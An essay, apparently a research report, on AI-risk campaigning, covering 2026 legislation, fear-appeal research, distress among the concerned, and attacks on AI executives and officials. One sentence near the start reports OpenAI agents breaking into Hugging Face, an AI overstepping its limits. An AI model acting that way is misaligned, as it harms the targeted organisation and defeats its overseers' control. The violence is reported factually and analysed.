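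Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, many of them after attacking technology companies. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) presents this as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. But it also describes a strong national swing towards the Democrats, so a Democrat who campaigned against data centres and won might have won without mentioning them.

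Even after a bad election, opponents of regulation have an easier task than its supporters, because they need to stop a bill at only one point. To become federal law, a bill has to pass the House, pass the Senate, where it usually needs 60 of the 100 votes, and be signed by the president.

### What moved Congress and the prime minister

Several bills in Congress came soon after real incidents. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, soon after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Lieu's office, directly links the bill to the break-in. Lieu was the only legislator who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before ControlAI began its work, so its briefings can't have been what first convinced him.

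Within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, dozens of members of Congress were promoting plans to regulate AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. One political adviser said that most politicians had never heard from an AI researcher. The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that the reaction to his resignation included lawmakers who rarely take part in debates about AI. In a bipartisan letter the following week, House members cited the Hugging Face attack as a turning point, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*.

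Campaigners have a stronger claim to have influenced the bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's office, is dated 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so Coxon's warning can't have prompted the bill. The bill also matches what ControlAI and others had been requesting for more than a year, a permanent ban and an international agreement. But the announcement came after the break-in, and Sanders had his own long-standing reasons to oppose powerful technology companies, so the campaigns may have supplied the idea of a ban without causing him to adopt it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of AI companies endorsed the bill and that it was unlikely to pass. It is still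 in committee.

Press accounts credit all this to incidents and insiders, and hardly mention marches or emails. The campaigns may still have had an effect, because a legislator would rather cite a cyberattack than a lobbyist, and a briefing in spring might help someone understand a break-in in July. ControlAI could help test this because it knows which congressional offices it briefed and when. Someone independent could then compare how often those members backed AI bills with how often similar members did before ControlAI had reached them.

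British politics followed a similar course. In September, the MPs and peers who backed Sobel's bill also asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 30 November, Burnham told MPs that the world was at a "tipping point" and called for an urgent international agreement, which he hopes to reach through the G20. A cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions three days earlier, and the AI Security Institute had just written to him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) quotes a commentator who credits the attack and the letter with changing Burnham's mind.

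Burnham is now using the G20 much as the campaigners asked, but the warning that seems to have reached him came from government researchers, whose institute was one of the successes of the insider approach. His proposals are also much milder than the ban the campaigners wanted. Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reports that they include openness about risks, prompt reporting of incidents and access for independent experts, and that Amodei quickly endorsed Burnham's call.

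## What happens when alarm outruns the means to act

A campaign that convinces people AI may kill them can still leave them with nothing useful to do about it. Health researchers have studied a similar problem since the 1950s, because a smoker who is terrified of cancer may quit smoking or just stop reading about cancer.

### Fear and efficacy

The main theory here is Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, which Allen and Witte (2004) describe in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*. In this model, a person who receives a frightening message first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they think they can do something effective, they try to reduce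 the danger. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear by denying the danger, avoiding the subject, or deciding that someone is manipulating them.

| Threat | Efficacy | Example | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A student expects AI to become dangerous within ten years and knows people who took a course and found safety jobs | Applies for the course |
| High | Low | A retired teacher finds a book about extinction convincing but thinks no letter or vote can affect AI companies | Avoids news about AI, or decides the book exaggerates |
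| Low | High | An office worker could easily email a representative but thinks AI is a minor problem | Doesn't bother |
| Low | Low | A voter thinks AI is a fad and that politicians never listen | Ignores the message |

In the model, the two parts of threat add together, as do the two parts of efficacy, but threat and efficacy multiply:

Motivation to reduce the danger = (severity + susceptibility) × (response efficacy + self-efficacy)

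Suppose the retired teacher rates each part from 0 to 5, and gives severity 5, susceptibility 3, response efficacy 1 and self-efficacy 2. The first two ratings add up to 8 and the last two to 3, so the product is 24. A more frightening book that raised susceptibility to 5 would increase the product to 30. Good evidence that letters influence legislators might instead raise response efficacy to 4, which would increase the product to 48. These invented numbers illustrate why, under the model, giving frightened people a good plan works better than frightening them more.

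### Whether fear backfires

Allen and Witte's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) combined the results of more than 100 articles, most of them about health. Stronger fear messages persuaded people slightly more, with correlations of 0.14 for attitudes, 0.11 for intentions and 0.15 for behaviour. They also produced more denial and avoidance, with a correlation of 0.20. Allen and Witte concluded that people became most defensive when a message aroused strong fear but gave them little confidence that they could do anything effective about the threat. They therefore warn that fear without a workable recommendation may backfire.

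Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) found no sign of this in *Appealing to Fear*, a larger analysis of 248 samples with 27,372 people. Frightening messages moved people towards the recommended attitudes and actions by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, the average person who saw such a message ended up closer to its advice than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message assured people that they could act or that acting would help, and still positive, at 0.21, when it didn't.

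The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Allen and Witte also found that a high-threat message with low efficacy persuaded people more than a low-threat one. Their warning is based mostly on defensive reactions, which Tannenbaum and colleagues didn't analyse. An alarming message could easily make some people act and others avoid the subject, and still have a positive average effect.

A stricter analysis gives more support to the model. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour. In the six that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, and the effect was 0.31 standard deviations. Six studies are few, but a campaign needs to change behaviour, and people often report intentions they never carry out.

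Campaigners probably gain little by making a frightening message more frightening. In 21 samples that compared high with moderate levels of fear, Tannenbaum and colleagues found a difference of −0.05, which could be chance. Messages that stressed only how severe a danger was improved attitudes and intentions, but the evidence that they changed behaviour was inconclusive. Many warnings about extinction also focus on severity, describing the worst possible outcome at length with little explanation of why readers should expect it in their lifetimes.

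All this evidence may transfer poorly to AI. A smoker can remove much of the danger by quitting, whereas no individual can stop a company from training a model. The closest category in the analysis, messages about the environment and society, had an average effect of 0.24, but it contained only 13 samples.

Climate communication is a better comparison. In a 2024 study, Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 approaches on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy facts about climate change increased people's willingness to share information on social media by 12%, more than any other approach. But none of the 11 made people do more of a tedious task that funded tree planting, and several made them do less. A campaign that measured only shares would have greatly overestimated the gloomy message's effect.

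### Reminders of death

Trippenbach and colleagues give a different reason to avoid talking about extinction. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and worldview. On this account, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" gets attention, but most people then dismiss it. The researchers suggest that people in AI safety are unusual because they can think about such a message and still function.

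The theory has weaker support than they imply. In a classic experiment, Americans who had written about their own death more strongly preferred someone who praised the United States to someone who criticised it. The Many Labs 4 project repeated the experiment at more than a dozen sites with well over 1,000 people and found no such effect, even where the theory's originators had advised on the design. Some of the theory's defenders dispute how the project analysed its data.

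Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the theory's predictions about persuasion more directly, since 89 of their samples had seen messages that mentioned death. None of the predictions held up. The results came closest to supporting the theory when the advice threatened people's self-esteem, such as telling tanners to stop tanning. Messages with such advice had an average effect of −0.11 when they mentioned death and 0.48 when they didn't, but this comparison had only 24 samples, and the margins of error overlapped. Extinction messages did come last in two surveys, but people may have found them less believable or less relevant to their own lives than messages about jobs.

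### Distress among the convinced

Much of what researchers know about distress over global threats comes from studies of climate change. Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries in 2021 and found that 59% were very or extremely worried about the climate, and about 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Those who thought their government was responding badly tended to be more distressed. This fits the idea that people cope worse when nobody seems to be acting, although anxious people may also judge governments more harshly.

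The same could be true of AI, but most people who say they fear extinction don't seem constantly distressed, since few of them rank AI among their top political issues. Under Witte's model, they would be avoiding the subject because they see no way to help, though some may never have been very afraid.

Distress is probably worst among the small number of people who think about the danger every day. Frightened employees of AI companies can at least work on the problem. A student who is frightened by the same arguments but can't find a place in the field doesn't have that option. If the danger is real, some fear is reasonable, and a campaign shouldn't hide the danger to spare people's feelings. But it should treat distress as a harm, especially when addressing teenagers, and be honest about what people can do.

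### People who prepare and find no place

Recruitment creates a more personal version of this problem. Someone hears that the world urgently needs AI safety researchers, spends months preparing, and then learns that hundreds of others want the same job. SPAR, for example, has to turn away most of its applicants. Many of them will have lost only a few evenings, but those who dropped out of university or left a job have lost much more.

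Rejection may also discourage people from helping in other ways. In Witte's terms, a rejected applicant still sees a serious threat but learns that they can't do the one thing the field asked of them. Some will try again. Others may leave for good, including people who would have made excellent civil servants or campaigners. The main programmes don't publish what becomes of the people they reject, so nobody knows how many leave.

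Recruiters can reduce the harm by being more careful about what they promise. Telling 20-year-olds that the field needs more people is misleading if it mainly needs experienced managers. A programme could also advise applicants to keep their jobs until they have an offer or a grant. That would slow down a few people who would have succeeded, and those who expect AGI within a couple of years may consider the delay too long. But the applicant bears most of the risk of quitting early, and should know the odds before deciding.

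### Threats and violence

OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices on 21 November 2025 after a man previously associated with Stop AI allegedly expressed interest in physically harming employees, according to a WIRED report quoted in *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* (Matrice Jacobine, 2025). The man, a co-founder of Stop AI, had announced that morning that he was no longer part of the group. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Stop AI says it had removed him, and that he was still missing in April 2026.

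The most serious attack on an AI executive came on 10 April 2026, when a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home and set fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas.

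The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that a man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's CEO was carrying kerosene and a document that called for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors. The document allegedly listed names and addresses and discussed "our impending extinction". He has pleaded not guilty to federal charges and to state charges that include attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that new details about his mental health emerged in court in July, so even if he is guilty, his beliefs about AI may be only part of the explanation.

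Other incidents have less to do with extinction. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son slept. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days before the shooting, a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data centre that Gibson supported. Police had made no arrest by late October, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026).

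Two days after the Molotov attack, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot at Altman's home. Thubron reports in *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* that police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm, but gives no motive.

*Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, September 2026) reported that protesters had wrecked an AI lab and left graffiti urging people to burn data centres. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, September 2026) described threats against local officials and arrests at public meetings.

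Violence is still rare. Exame reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, classed the attacks on Gibson's and Altman's homes as terrorism and thinks opposition to AI could motivate more terrorism, but found no coordinated campaign. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) found that explicit, credible threats made up only a small share of online opposition to data centres.

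### Who is to blame for the violence

Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* argues that talk of doom helped radicalise the Stop AI co-founder. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that after the attack on Altman's home, San Francisco's district attorney asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. A person who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone can talk themselves into violence, even if the people who convinced them abhor it.

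But the companies' own claims may contribute too. Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) think that presenting disruptive AI as inevitable can make people desperate. The Soufan Center (2026) found that people posting against AI were often angry that companies and governments seemed indifferent, and that decisions about AI seemed undemocratic. Companies that tell the public nothing can stop AI lower people's sense of efficacy as much as campaigners who predict certain doom.

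PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) argues that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because frightened people would otherwise act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. Moderators warned him about one they considered ambiguous. According to KRDO, he had also talked with podcast hosts about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare.

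Moreno-Gama therefore knew about a peaceful group, but knowing about it did not prevent the attack he is accused of. PauseAI can reply that he never attended an event or joined a campaign, so he had little contact with anyone who might have noticed a change in him. The Stop AI co-founder is a harder case for PauseAI's argument because he helped build a group and worked closely with its members.

Opposition to data centres also fits poorly with the idea that violence comes from having no other options. Opponents have public meetings, local votes and a record of winning, including a statewide moratorium in New York on the largest data centres. Yet someone shot at Gibson's door just after opponents had lost a decision. Peaceful channels may well prevent some violence, but not all of it, particularly if people expect every attempt to succeed.

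### Predictions that fail

Warnings that name a date attract attention and give people a reason to act now, but the date may pass without a disaster. The scenario *AI 2027* has a year in its title. When it came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but thought it would probably arrive later. Many people who heard about the scenario through videos will remember the year but not the uncertainty.

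A simple calculation shows how much trust a forecaster could lose by missing a date. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the forecaster is reliable. Dated warnings come true half the time if the forecaster is reliable and a tenth of the time if not. After one failure, the chance that the forecaster is reliable falls to 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 36%. After two failures, it is 24%. The listener is right to lose some trust, but a forecaster who had given a range of years with probabilities would have lost less.

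Research on tornado warnings suggests that false alarms can affect behaviour. Simmons and Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms, presumably because people there had become less willing to take shelter. People know within an hour whether a tornado warning was a false alarm, but they can argue for years about whether a warning about AI was wrong or only early.

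### Political division

A louder movement could also make AI a more partisan issue. Messages written to help one party could widen the current split between Republicans and Democrats, though the open letters of 2023 don't seem to have caused it.

A campaign that presents AI as a weapon of billionaires who support the president might recruit many Democrats while persuading Republicans that the danger was made up for partisan reasons. More people would be alarmed, but a bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate might become harder to pass.

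In Transformer, Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works at an AI company, says he expects an alliance with broader anti-AI groups to fill up with passionate people who misunderstand the subject. He gives arguments about data centres' water use as an example. Once such people make up most of a movement, its leaders may find it hard to accept a compromise that addresses loss of control but leaves the data centres running.

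### Warnings that helped to start AI companies

Perhaps the most harmful side effect of early warnings about AI is that they encouraged some people to build it. By 2014, Elon Musk was publicly comparing AI's dangers to those of nuclear weapons. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to him that AI development almost certainly couldn't be stopped, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety.

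In 2023 Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when few investors took the idea seriously, and being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky is one of Altman's fiercest critics, and Altman may have enjoyed giving him the credit. But the claim about DeepMind's funding has some support, because its founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised.

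No one can measure how much this accelerated AI. Neural networks began to beat older methods at recognising images in 2012, and large technology companies already had strong commercial reasons to invest. Someone would have built large language models without OpenAI. Still, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT started an intense race, and a less ambitious company might have waited longer. The warnings could plausibly have brought that race forward by a year or more.

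Witte's model helps explain what happened. Musk and Altman believed in the threat and were confident in their own abilities, so they acted. They thought the most effective action was to build the dangerous technology before someone worse did. A campaign can fail this way even if its audience feels able to act, because frightened people will choose their own response if nobody offers them a better one. Rich and talented people are the most likely to find a response of their own, so field-builders who seek them out should be especially clear about what they hope these people will do.

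### Whether to wait for the channels

Transformer quotes the writer Erik Hoel's argument that campaigners should keep raising the alarm even before there are enough jobs, groups and bills for everyone who responds. Hoel wrote that the right response to climate change in 1970 was activism, not a foolproof plan or giving up for lack of one. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day that April, and in December the government created the Environmental Protection Agency, which few officials would have set up before the public demanded it.

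AI safety has developed similarly. Many of its organisations and bills appeared only after ChatGPT and the incidents of 2026 had alarmed people. Funders are more willing to pay for training when thousands of people are applying, and legislators to sponsor a bill when voters are asking for one. If campaigners and organisations wait for each other, neither may start.

The weakness in this argument is that interest fades. Suppose a news event makes 10,000 people want to help, and the number still interested halves every six months. If an organisation starts expanding right after the event and takes a year, about 2,500 people will still be interested when it finishes. If it had instead expanded a year before the event, it would have spent that year paying for unused staff and rooms without knowing whether the event would happen.

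The best policy therefore depends on how long each channel takes to build. An email tool, a mailing list or a short online course costs little to keep ready and can serve many thousands of people. Supervised research jobs take years to create, so a campaign shouldn't promise them to a mass audience. Hoel is right that the public doesn't need to wait for a complete plan, but an organisation about to release a video to millions usually has time to decide what it wants viewers to do.

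### What campaigns and fellowships have tried

The remedy with the most evidence is a specific request. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear messages had twice as much effect when they recommended doing something once (0.43) as when they recommended doing it repeatedly (0.21). They also list experiments that tested efficacy directly. Wong and Cappella tested an anti-smoking message on 555 people and found almost no effect on intentions with low efficacy (−0.01) but a large effect with high efficacy (0.81). Wurtele and Maddux found no such benefit. Their message had its largest effect (1.42) without any statement about efficacy, though each comparison had only 40 people.

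Tools for emailing a representative fit this research well because they ask people to do one quick thing. They clearly get people to act, but they do less to show that the action works, since emails from ControlAI's British supporters won very few signatures. Telling supporters that their email will change a politician's mind would be misleading. An honest message could say that one email does very little but thousands help to get a meeting. That may be less inspiring, but it won't leave people feeling deceived.

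PauseAI suggests actions for people with five minutes, an hour or five hours, so everyone has something they can manage. The hope is that people who take a small step will later take a larger one, but they might instead feel that they have done their part. PauseAI could find out by counting how many people who sign up through the five-minute option attend a meeting within six months.

Local groups offer company as well as tasks, which may help people who are distressed. Members can also notice if someone begins to talk about violence. Both claims rest mostly on common sense. Surveys have measured whether such groups influenced people's careers, but not whether they made anyone less afraid.

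PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack on Altman's home, as did the Future of Life Institute in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI also banned Moreno-Gama from its server, and stopped a moderator from deleting his messages once staff realised investigators might need them. Public condemnations tell supporters where a group stands and make it harder for opponents to portray the whole movement as violent. They probably have less influence on an isolated person who already thinks the group is too timid. Warning people early and reporting credible threats to the police seem more likely to prevent an attack, but attacks are too rare for any group to measure this from its own records.

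Referring rejected applicants elsewhere would be much easier to test. A fellowship could tell people when they had met its standard and missed out only for lack of space, send them a list of similar programmes, and pass on their details with their consent. MATS turned down about 2,000 people in summer 2026. With a group that size, it could give this help to a randomly chosen half and send the rest the usual rejection. If 14% of those who got the help were working in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 10% of the others, the trial would have roughly a 79% chance of detecting the difference. It would take a few emails and some staff time, and nobody would lose a fellowship place.
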